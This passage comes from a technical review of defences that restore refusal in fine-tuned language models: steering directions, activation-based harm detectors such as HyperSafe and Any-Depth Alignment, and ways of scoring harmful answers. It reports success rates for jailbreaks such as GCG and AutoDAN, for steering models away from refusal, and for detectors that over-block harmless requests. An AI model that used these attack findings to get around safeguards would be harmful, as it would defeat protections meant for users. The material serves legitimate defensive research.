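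The aligned model's direction may even work better than the fine-tuned model's own. Chhabra and colleagues compared the two in a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat by strengthening each direction in the weights of the same layer. GCG, an attack that adds computer-optimised text to a request, succeeded 31% of the time without the change, 25% with the fine-tuned model's direction strengthened, and 4% with the aligned model's direction strengthened. At the last prompt token, the layer's output along the aligned direction differed much more between harmful and harmless requests, so strengthening it was more selective. They also found that the layer's own weights contributed little to the weakened signal, which had already faded in earlier layers. However, the experiment covered only one model, which had never stopped refusing plain AdvBench requests, so it tests resistance to jailbreaks more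 than the restoration of lost refusal.

SafetyLock's researchers tested it on their own fine-tunes, while Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models made by other people. They extracted a direction from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and added it to eight public models from the same family as a removable weight patch. Before patching, these models scored an average of 4.9 points below the aligned Instruct model on safety. The patch raised their scores by about 8.5 points with little change in over-refusal or general ability. On Qwen models, safety gains came with a greater decline in responses to harmless requests. A direction from the original aligned model can thus transfer to unfamiliar fine-tunes, but it may not work as well in every model family.

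### Making the push vanish for harmless requests

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the constant push with one that depends on the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh,

where Δ is a matrix and λ sets the strength. They want Δh to be close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. A gate makes a yes-or-no decision, whereas here the size of the push varies smoothly with the activation.

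To get this behaviour, they collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the null space, the set of directions along which these activations are nearly zero. They build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation h that lies in the null space, so Ph is nearly zero for harmless prompts like those in the sample. They then set Δ = MP and choose M by regularised least squares to bring MPh close to r for a sample of malicious prompts. They can calculate M directly from a formula, without iterative training.

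This is impossible in the earlier example because the harmless activations (2, 2) and (0, 1) span both dimensions, so the only matrix that sends both to zero is the zero matrix. Suppose instead that each activation has a third number, which is 0 for harmless requests and 0.5 for harmful ones. A matrix that multiplies r by twice the third number gives harmless requests no push and harmful requests a push of exactly r. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for such a matrix.

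Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against jailbreaks, not on models that had lost refusal through fine-tuning. They report more refusals and less damage to general ability than with earlier steering methods. Fine-tuning could weaken the method by reducing the third number for harmful requests. If that number fell from 0.5 to 0.2, those requests would get only 40% of the intended push. Fine-tuning could also move harmless activations into what used to be the null space, and they would then be pushed too. Cao and colleagues found that activations at the last template token moved a long way in every fine-tuned version, even where refusal held up. The median shift was 0.84 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages.

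An operator could recompute P from the fine-tuned model's activations on harmless prompts, which would address the second problem but not the first. There is some evidence that the general idea works in fine-tuned models. Chhabra and colleagues edited the weights of their five fine-tuned models to add a push that scales with the activation, and false refusals rose by only 0.2 points on average.

### Models that reason before they answer

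Many newer models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses and measured how often it complied.

| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
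| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | The one written under steering | 48% |

Removing the model's original reasoning raised compliance under steering from 39% to 70%, so that reasoning had partly counteracted the steering. Reasoning written under steering led to compliance in almost half the cases even after the steering had stopped. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the activations and the text the model has already written.

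Restoring refusal would require steering in the opposite direction, which this experiment didn't test. If the effect is symmetrical, steering only at the end would be less effective on a fine-tuned model that has already reasoned its way towards a harmful answer, so steering should start with the first token of the reasoning. The evidence comes from a single model whose refusals on these requests were intact, so both points need testing on a model whose refusals fine-tuning has weakened.

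### The original safety training matters too

Whether steering works may also depend on how the model learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) safety-trained each of three base models in three ways: on example answers, on examples that include reasoning about whether a request is safe, and on pairs of better and worse answers. The training method changed the refusal direction in all three models, and training with reasoning produced the most distinctive one.

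In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, training on plain examples or pairs concentrated the refusal signal in the middle-to-late layers, where its size peaked. After training with reasoning, the signal rose gradually through the network. Adding a direction at one well-chosen layer seems better suited to the first pattern than the second. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model's architecture also affected how reliably they could steer refusal. No training method produced refusals that were at once spread across many components, easy to correct with small edits and achieved with little loss of general ability. They studied freshly aligned models that had not been weakened by later fine-tuning, but their results are a reason to choose the layer and strength separately for each base model.

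### What happens if someone fine-tunes the model again?

A developer who builds an added direction into a model's weights may later fine-tune the model on new data. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits last. They edited five chat models to remove refusal, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and then trained them further. After supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, the refusal rate rose to 61%, and the edit had lost 69% of its effect. After reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a separate model rated highly, the refusal rate was 7%, and the edit had lost only 2% of its effect.

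Supervised fine-tuning brought refusal back while reversing less than 1% of the edit to the weights, so the models must have refused through a different mechanism. Glass and colleagues attribute the return of refusal to the fine-tuning data, because about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples are refusals. A developer who stores an added direction in the weights therefore can't confirm that it still works by checking that it is still there.

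These experiments removed refusal, but a repair has to add it. Glass and colleagues also tested an edit that added a behaviour, shorter answers. On average, it kept 73% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning, but in one of the five models the effect disappeared. A stored edit that adds refusal could likewise fade if the new data contain helpful answers and no refusals, but none of these studies tested this.

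Glass and colleagues prefer steering at inference time when the operator can access the activations, because the operator can recompute the vector after each round of fine-tuning. They also warn that behaviour that has returned through a different mechanism may no longer depend on the original direction. If fine-tuning can shift compliance to a different mechanism in the same way, recomputing the vector might not be enough, and the operator would have to measure the harmful response rate again.

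## Can a detector that reads the model's own activations decide when to refuse?

A detector computes a harm score from the model's activations and, if the score is too high, sends a prewritten refusal in place of the model's answer. Unlike steering, this doesn't rely on the fine-tuned model to write the refusal. It needs only the harm signal in the activations, which usually survives fine-tuning.

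A detector can check the prompt once, before the model starts to answer, as in HyperSafe (July 2026), or check repeatedly while the model writes, as in Any-Depth Alignment (October 2025).

### How HyperSafe scores a prompt

Aliev and colleagues attach a small transformer, which they call a side network, to the fine-tuned model. It has 12 layers, and its vectors are a quarter as long as the main model's, so it adds only 3% to 4% to the number of parameters. Each side layer k combines the main model's activations at a matching layer with the output of the previous side layer:

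input to side layer k = μₖ × (shortened activations of the main model) + (1 − μₖ) × (output of side layer k − 1).

The gate μₖ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. After the last side layer, HyperSafe averages all the token vectors, and a small classifier turns the average into a score λ between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). If λ is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. If it is lower, the fine-tuned model answers exactly as it would without HyperSafe, because the side network never changes the main model's activations.

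### Generating a detector for each fine-tuned model

Training a side network in the ordinary way takes thousands of labelled prompts and a separate training run for every fine-tuned model. To avoid this, Aliev and colleagues use a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Setting up HyperSafe on a new model takes less than a minute on one graphics processor:

1. The operator runs 50 calibration prompts from the model's own task through it, such as 50 mathematics questions for a mathematics model.
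2. At each layer, the software averages the activations at the last token over the 50 prompts. The resulting vectors, one per layer, form the model's activation fingerprint.
3. The software splits each vector into a direction and the logarithm of its length. The vector (3, 4), for example, has length 5, so it becomes the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the number 1.61.
4. The hypernetwork, which has about 230 million parameters, turns the fingerprint into the weights of a side network in a single pass.

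The hypernetwork learns from pairs, each made up of a fine-tuned model and a side network that works for it. To make each pair, Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on one dataset with LoRA. They then trained a side network on about 7,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and harmless prompts from the fine-tuning task. Every side network started from the same initial weights, which makes the finished weights easier to compare.

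Three losses train the hypernetwork. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the weights it generates and those of the trained side network. The classification and functional losses measure how well the generated side network scores prompts. Both use binary cross-entropy,

−[m log λ + (1 − m) log(1 − λ)],

where m is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The classification loss uses the calibration prompts behind the fingerprint, and the functional loss uses a separate set, to check that the detector also works on other prompts. The total is

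reconstruction + 10 × classification + 5 × functional.

The last two terms are useful because a small error in an important weight can change the detector's decisions while barely affecting the reconstruction loss.

### Results on new fine-tuned models

Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 22 datasets covering question answering, mathematics, code, classification and general instructions. In each of three splits, they trained the hypernetwork on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on the other four. This gave 12 test models per family. The table shows average harmful response rates.

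| Model | Test set | Aligned base model | Fine-tuned | With HyperSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |

With HyperSafe, the highest rate for any test model on any test set was 0.7%, and accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks fell by less than one point on average. Training did not use AdvBench or HEx-PHI, so the detector must have learned more than the wording of the BeaverTails prompts.

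The rates with HyperSafe are also lower than those of the aligned base models. HyperSafe is therefore stricter than the original safety training and blocks some requests that those models answered harmfully.

### What the ablations found

Aliev and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time, using Llama-3-8B and one of the three splits. When they removed the harmless prompts from the functional loss, the detector blocked far too much, and average task accuracy fell from 61.6% to 48.9%. The harmful response rate was 0.0%, so that metric alone would not have shown the problem.

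In another experiment, the HyperSafe researchers removed all the instruction-following datasets from the hypernetwork's training. The harmful response rate rose from 0.05% to 4.88%, while task accuracy barely changed. They conclude that this kind of data matters most for safety, but the number of missing datasets could explain part of the increase. This experiment removed six of the 18 datasets, while their other removals took out only two or three. They also report that HyperSafe tolerates losing up to four datasets and gets sharply worse beyond that.

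The number of calibration prompts mainly affected over-blocking. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 82.3% with ten prompts and 86.9% with 50. The harmful response rate never exceeded 0.4%, even with 200 prompts.

### Does every fine-tuned model need its own detector?

HyperSafe is based on the idea that a detector should fit the particular model it protects, but the experiments give this only limited support. The software computes the fingerprint from the fine-tuned model's activations on its own task, without subtracting the aligned model's activations. The fingerprint therefore reflects the subject and format of the prompts as well as any change caused by fine-tuning. Mathematics questions and news articles would give different fingerprints even in a model without fine-tuning.

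When Aliev and colleagues left out the task-specific calibration prompts, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points and the harmful response rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%. This suggests the fingerprint mostly helps the detector recognise harmless task prompts. They also generated side networks for four LoRA models and reused these networks unchanged on models fully fine-tuned on the same data. The average harmful response rate fell from 14.6% to 0.1%, so a detector made for one model can work on another that learned the same task.

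They didn't test the obvious simpler alternative, a single probe trained once on the aligned model. Cao and colleagues trained such a probe, and it still worked at the request's last token in all 138 of their fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In the models whose refusals had weakened, the activations at this token had moved by a median of about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. But the gap between those averages along the probe's direction stayed the same. Such a probe needs only a few thousand weights, compared with a few hundred million in a side network.

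HyperSafe might still do better in practice. The harmless requests in Cao and colleagues' experiments were general instructions, and the same probe might give a higher score to a multiple-choice question or a news article. An old threshold can also stop working after a model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a worst case in which the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the probe's AUROC hardly changed. Generating a new detector for each model could prevent this, but testing that would require a direct comparison.

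### What HyperSafe's tests leave open

All 22 fine-tuning datasets contained ordinary data, so the results don't cover models fine-tuned on harmful examples. Lee and colleagues found that the aligned model's threshold often failed after that kind of training, and such a model's fingerprint might differ from all those in the hypernetwork's training set. Aliev and colleagues also tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks or prompts written to get a low score from the side network.

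The larger gap in the evidence concerns over-refusal. During training, each side network learned to separate harmful BeaverTails prompts from harmless prompts belonging to one task. It may have learned to detect harm, or only to detect whether a prompt resembles the task. A detector that recognizes only the task would still block nearly all harmful requests and leave task accuracy almost unchanged, as the experiments found. But it would also refuse harmless requests outside the task, such as a request to a mathematics model for a soup recipe. Aliev and colleagues did not test harmless prompts of this kind, so their results cannot rule out this problem.

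They also didn't use a standard over-refusal set, which contains harmless requests with alarming words. Detectors often wrongly flag such requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The detector shows signs of over-blocking even within the tasks. HyperSafe lowered the accuracy of the Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly from 37.8% to 34.4%. About 9% of the correct answers were lost, presumably because the detector blocked those prompts.

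The reported harmful response rates before HyperSafe is applied are inconsistent. For Llama-3-8B fine-tuned with LoRA on ARC, a set of science questions, the main results give a rate of 41.7% on BeaverTails. The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning gives 8.6%, which doesn't match the ARC model's rate on any of the three test sets. The figures for BoolQ also differ, at 9.7% and 18.6%. The differences may come from separate training runs, since repeat runs can vary widely. The rates with HyperSafe are near zero in both places, but it is uncertain how much damage it repaired.

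### The comparison with Llama Guard 4

Aliev and colleagues compared HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta that reads text and has no access to the protected model's activations. They report these "harmful rates" for Llama-3-8B:

| Test set | Llama Guard 4 | HyperSafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | 53.6% | 0.1% |

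The two columns measure different things. Llama Guard's figure is the share of harmful prompts it failed to flag, while HyperSafe's is the share that led to a harmful answer, averaged over the 12 fine-tuned models. A missed prompt doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, because the fine-tuned model may still refuse it. Without any filter, the fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful answers to 22.4% of the BeaverTails prompts. Adding a filter couldn't have raised that rate, so Llama Guard's 53.6% on BeaverTails can't be a rate of harmful answers.

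A rough correction is to assume that the models responded harmfully to the prompts Llama Guard missed at the same rate as to those it caught. The harmful response rate with Llama Guard would then be about 12% on BeaverTails (0.536 × 22.4%) and 1.5% on each of the other two sets. HyperSafe would still do better, but by much less on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. Those two sets are the fairer tests, as Aliev and colleagues acknowledge, because HyperSafe's side networks were trained on BeaverTails data.

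HyperSafe's result on AdvBench is nevertheless strong. The Llama model fine-tuned on OpenHermes, a set of general instructions, gave harmful answers to 85.6% of the 520 requests without a defence and to none with HyperSafe. The detector must have caught all of the roughly 445 that the model would have answered harmfully. But the comparison does not include how many harmless prompts each system blocks.

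### Checking in the middle of an answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reinserts the assistant header, the fixed template tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, partway through an answer. A chat model normally processes the header once, just before it answers. Suppose a jailbreak has led the model 100 tokens into a harmful answer. If the software inserts the header again there, the next token is formatted as the start of a new turn, where safety training trained the model to refuse. The preceding text now includes the harmful content as well as the request, and aligned models often refuse.

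Zhang and colleagues built two defences on this effect. The lookahead version, which they call "rethinking", needs no training:

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the header.
2. The model writes up to 20 more tokens in the copy.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the real answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the answer continues.

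The probe version also inserts the header but generates no text. A logistic-regression probe classifies the activations at one header token, in one middle layer, as harmful or harmless. Because the model already holds its computations for the earlier text in memory, each check takes about as much compute as generating one token.

### Why the header gives a clearer signal than the latest token

A probe could use the activations at the latest token of the answer instead of those at the header. Zhang and colleagues compared the two positions on harmful and harmless answers, checking every 25 tokens. Probes at the header were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out answers in models from several families, and probes at the latest token were consistently less accurate. As the answers grew longer, the activations for harmful and harmless answers moved apart at the header but overlapped more at the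 latest token.

They attribute this to safety training, which repeatedly used the header as the place where the model refuses or complies. The activations there combine evidence from everything earlier in the conversation. At an ordinary word in the middle of an answer, the model mainly has to continue the sentence, so its activations carry a lot of information about grammar and subject that is unrelated to harm.

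Two further results support this explanation. Inserting a line break gave a much weaker signal than inserting any of the header's special tokens, so interrupting the text isn't enough to produce the stronger signal. In one example from Gemma 2, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer and became much more active when the header appeared.

The header's position also explains why a check partway through the answer can succeed where one before the answer fails. Before the model had written anything, the harmful and harmless cases overlapped even at the header. Jailbreak prompts disguise the request, but the harmful answer that follows is usually much easier to recognise.

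### Results before fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues first tested unmodified chat models by supplying the opening of a harmful answer and having the model continue it. With a 500-token opening, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on four sets of harmful requests. The lookahead version raised the refusal rate to between 79.2% and 93.6%, and the probe version raised it to at least 99.7%.

The probe's result may slightly overstate how well it detects harmful content. Its harmful training examples came from a GPT model that the researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, and they produced the harmful openings for the test the same way. The probe could have learned something about that model's style as well as the content of its answers.

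The jailbreak tests avoid this problem because each model wrote its own answers. The table shows average success rates for four jailbreaks on 50 AdvBench requests, with a check every 25 tokens. An attack counts as successful if no check leads to a refusal.

| Model | No defence | Lookahead | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
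| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The lookahead version depends on how reliably the model itself refuses, and Ministral, which was easy to jailbreak, often complied again after the second header. The probe version doesn't need the model to write a refusal, and it worked almost equally well on all five models.

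False alarms were rare. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe flagged 0.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest and at most 1.8% of the questions in seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and code. The lookahead version flagged 6.2% of the XSTest requests.

### Any-Depth Alignment on fine-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA for up to 1,000 steps, either on Alpaca or on a public set of harmful answers. They repeated the tests with harmful openings and jailbreaks at several points in training.

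The probe remained effective against harmful openings. With it, Gemma still refused more than 99% of the time with 100-token openings after 1,000 training steps on Alpaca. After training on harmful answers, the rate was about 90% for Gemma and close to 100% for Llama-2. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma trained to refuse partway through an answer. Its refusal rate with 100-token openings fell from 90% to 10% after 50 steps on Alpaca.

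The paper shows the lookahead version's refusal rates only as curves, without giving the numbers. It describes this version as more stable than the specially trained model but less resilient than the probe. This is expected, because the fine-tuned model still has to start a refusal after the header, and fine-tuning damages that ability. But the model doesn't have to finish the refusal, because the software ends the answer as soon as it finds a refusal phrase. The lookahead version therefore avoids the main weakness of forced openings, where a damaged model refuses and then complies.

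The jailbreak results are less reassuring. These are the average success rates of the same four attacks against the probe version:

| Model | Training data | Before | 100 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | Alpaca | 2.0% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful answers | 2.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
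| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers | 1.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

The averages obscure one large failure, against AutoDAN, an attack that writes readable jailbreak prompts. AutoDAN succeeded on 2% of requests to the original Gemma and on 50% after the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca for 500 steps. Fine-tuning on harmful answers raised the attack's success rate only to 20%.

Strangely, harmless data weakened the detector more than harmful data did. One possible explanation is that the harm signal itself faded. Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakens this signal at the last template token, and on Gemma, Any-Depth Alignment uses the token just before it. The signal might still be strong enough for a long, openly harmful answer but too weak for a disguised request with a milder answer.

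Another possible explanation is the scoring rule, which counts an attack as successful whenever no check leads to a refusal, even if the answer is harmless. Alpaca contains many short answers, so a model trained on it may give brief or useless replies to a complicated jailbreak prompt. The probe would be right not to flag those, and a reply of fewer than 25 tokens might end before the first check. A model trained on harmful answers would produce text that is easier to flag. Judging whether the answers are harmful would show which explanation is right.

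Zhang and colleagues also tried turning off the LoRA adapter while the model processed the inserted header, so that the original weights computed the activations for the probe. They report modest, consistent improvements on Gemma, but their figures are mixed. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the AutoDAN attack's success rate fell from 50% to 38%, while the GCG attack's rose from 18% to 36%.

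These fine-tunes may also have been mild, since the learning rate was one-twentieth the rate that both Aliev and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used for LoRA. The tests with harmful openings and jailbreaks don't show how often the fine-tuned models answered plain harmful requests, so it is unclear how much ordinary refusal they had lost. The over-refusal tests used only the original models, so the false-alarm rate after fine-tuning is also unknown.

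### Checking the prompt or checking the answer

A check on the prompt can stop a harmful answer before the user gets any of it. But it has to predict from the request alone whether the answer will be harmful, so it will miss harmful requests that look innocent and harmful answers that a fine-tuned model gives to ordinary questions. It will also block some requests that the model would have handled well. For example, someone who asks about a dangerous drug combination might get a standard refusal instead of a useful warning.

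A check during the answer has more evidence than a check of the prompt alone. If a user asks how to kill a process, the answer soon contains computer commands, which makes the request's meaning clear. This may be why the mid-answer probe flagged so few XSTest requests, though nobody has run HyperSafe on the same set. *Root Defense Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that judging only the prompt wastes the evidence in the model's own output, and that refusing after a single evaluation can make a model much less helpful. Its method corrects the answer step by step while the model writes it.

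A detector's accuracy also depends on when it checks the answer. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SafeProbing, which temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" to an unfinished answer and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest signal found during the answer separated harmful answers from harmless ones much better than a single check at the end. The signal was clearest just after the harmful text and faded as the model wrote more. The final version checks a random 20% of steps, using a copy of the model trained further for the task. Across seven jailbreaks, the average share of attacks blocked rose from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

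Waiting can let some harmful text reach the user. With a check every 100 tokens, up to 100 harmful tokens may appear before the software stops the answer, enough for a short set of instructions. Checking more often reduces the amount of harmful text that gets through. An operator could also hold back each block of text until it passes the check, but this would delay the answer.

Repeated checks also give more chances for a false alarm. If each of n checks had an independent probability p of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

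1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A detector that checks a 500-token answer every 25 tokens makes 20 checks. If the checks were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 2% of harmless answers would trigger an alarm. At 1% per check, about 18% would. Checks on the same answer aren't independent, so the true figures would probably be lower, but an operator should still measure false alarms over whole answers.

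A detector that runs during the answer may still be responding mainly to the request. The activations at each new token depend on the prompt as well as the answer, and in most safety datasets the harmful content starts near the beginning of the answer. A probe could therefore score well by flagging every answer to a harmful request, including refusals. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) introduces a test for this, which includes safe refusals of harmful requests, as well as answers that turn harmful only after a safe passage. The company's probe scores the request and the answer separately at every token. On 210 manually checked examples, its answer score ranked harmful tokens above safe ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the best of four versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate safety model that checks text as it appears. Ant Group adapted its probe to each of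 29 open models, so anyone using it on a further fine-tune would need to check that it still works.

A prompt detector with a high threshold could block only the most obviously harmful requests, which would keep over-refusal low, and a mid-answer detector could check the answers to the rest. This combination would help least when a disguised request leads to a disguised answer, because both detectors would probably miss it.

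## How is recovery measured, and which numbers can be trusted?

To test a recovery method, researchers usually fine-tune an aligned model, switch on the defence, send harmful requests and score the answers. They also check that the model can still do its task. *Antibody* (2026), which presents a training-time defence, uses a typical set-up. It fine-tunes Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. It then measures harmful answers on 699 requests and accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems, averaged over three runs. Each of these choices affects the result. Scoring is a particular problem because two scorers can report very different rates of harmful answers for the same set of responses.

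### What the test sets contain

| Test set | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 520 short, direct requests for harmful instructions or text |
| HEx-PHI | 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies forbid |
| BeaverTails | Questions covering 14 categories of harm, with answers that people labelled safe or unsafe |
| HarmBench | Direct requests (the standard set) and requests that come with a background passage (the contextual set) |
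| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests hidden in longer prompts, using tricks collected from real users |
| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that sound alarming and 200 harmful ones with similar wording |
| OR-Bench | Harmless requests that models tend to refuse, plus a smaller set of toxic ones |

The first five test whether a model refuses when it should. XSTest and OR-Bench mainly test over-refusal, but both also contain harmful requests, which makes their results easy to misread. Chawla and colleagues report AlignBeam's refusal rate on XSTest as over-refusal, apparently over all 450 prompts. By that measure, a perfect model would score 44% because it would refuse the 200 harmful prompts, so their figure of 40% for the Llama base model could include many correct refusals. They also treat OR-Bench's toxic prompts as harmless. Refusals on that set rose from 12.3% to 56.8%, which they count as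 a drawback, but the rise is probably an improvement.

### Three ways to score an answer

The scoring method that needs the least compute searches for refusal phrases. Chawla and colleagues look for 22 of them anywhere in the answer, including "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", so an answer that explains how to commit a crime and adds that it is illegal counts as a refusal. Lee and colleagues search only the first 400 characters. They also require a perplexity below 50 under the original model, meaning the text must be reasonably predictable to that model, and this removes most gibberish.

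The second kind of scorer is a classifier trained to recognise harmful output. Llama Guard 3 takes the request and the answer and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". HarmBench's classifier outputs "yes" if the answer carries out the requested behaviour. Neither checks whether the model refused. WildGuard labels harm and refusal separately. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) combines three classifiers and counts an answer as unsafe if at least two flag it.

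A large general model can also act as judge, following written instructions. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether each answer refused and, as a separate question, whether it gave useful harmful content. StrongREJECT, another scorer, asks a judge whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer is, on scales from 1 to 5. Its score is

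(1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8,

where "refused" is 1 or 0. A refusal scores 0, a detailed and convincing harmful answer scores 1, and a vague one rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5.

### How far do judges agree?

Judges can agree on most answers and still be unreliable on the harmful ones. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with Claude on 95.2% of 250 answers when asked about harmful content. But Claude had flagged only 21 answers and GPT-4o 19. Two judges who flagged answers at random at those rates would agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

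(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.67.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude agreed more closely with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.86.

Disagreement between judges doesn't always affect the conclusion. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other judges agreed with the main one on only 85% to 91% of answers to harmful requests. Yet the defence's compliance rate stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% whichever judge the researchers used. That difference matters little when the defence has a large effect, but it could reverse the ranking of two defences with similar compliance rates.

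*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language model judges recognise explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. This is a problem for recovery research because many of the fine-tuned models that need protection give medical, legal or financial advice.

### One set of answers, two rates

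Suppose that a fine-tuned model gives these ten answers to ten harmful requests:

| Kind of answer | Number | Phrase matching | Harm classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that" | 3 | Refused | Safe |
| "That would hurt people, so let's talk about something else" | 2 | Not refused | Safe |
| Repetitive nonsense | 2 | Not refused | Safe |
| "I'm sorry", then the full instructions | 1 | Refused | Unsafe |
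| The full instructions | 2 | Not refused | Unsafe |

Of ten requests, the model refused five, answered three harmfully and produced nonsense for two. Phrase matching finds four refusals, so a researcher who treats every other response as harmful would report a harmful response rate of 60%. The classifier gives 30%, which matches the actual rate.

Now suppose a defence replaces the two nonsense answers with standard refusals. The refusal rate rises from 40% to 60%, but the harmful response rate stays at 30%, so the defence has made the model more coherent without preventing any harmful responses.

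In practice, scorers disagree for all of these reasons. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests in two ways, by searching for refusal phrases and by using Llama Guard 3. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, or about 11%. In 92% of these disagreements, the answer contained none of the listed refusal phrases but Llama Guard rated it safe. The other 736 answers contained a refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated them unsafe.

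In one layer-freezing experiment, whether the defence appeared to work depended on the scorer. Phrase matching showed OLMo-2-13B refusing no more often with the freeze than without it, while Llama Guard showed unsafe answers falling from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, depending on the run. Across six models, the frozen versions gave 535 answers that were safe but matched no refusal phrase. Nearly all were fluent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. One repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". Llama Guard was therefore probably more accurate here.

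### AlignBeam under two scorers

In AlignBeam's tests, the Llama 3.1 base model refused 15.0% of standard HarmBench requests by phrase matching, but the HarmBench classifier rated 49.1% of the model's answers as not harmful. Chawla and colleagues attribute the gap to answers that were nonsensical or repetitive rather than refusals.

The AlignBeam paper uses phrase matching as its main measure and calls the resulting gain a lower bound on the true safety gain. Its figures contradict this. Averaged over the five models, AlignBeam raised refusals on AdvBench by 53.4 points, but raised the share of answers judged not harmful by only 30.7 points (from 66.5% to 97.2%). On HarmBench's standard requests, the gains were 50.5 and 35.0 points. Phrase matching makes the defence look better at preventing harm than it was, because it counts replacing nonsense with a refusal as a gain.

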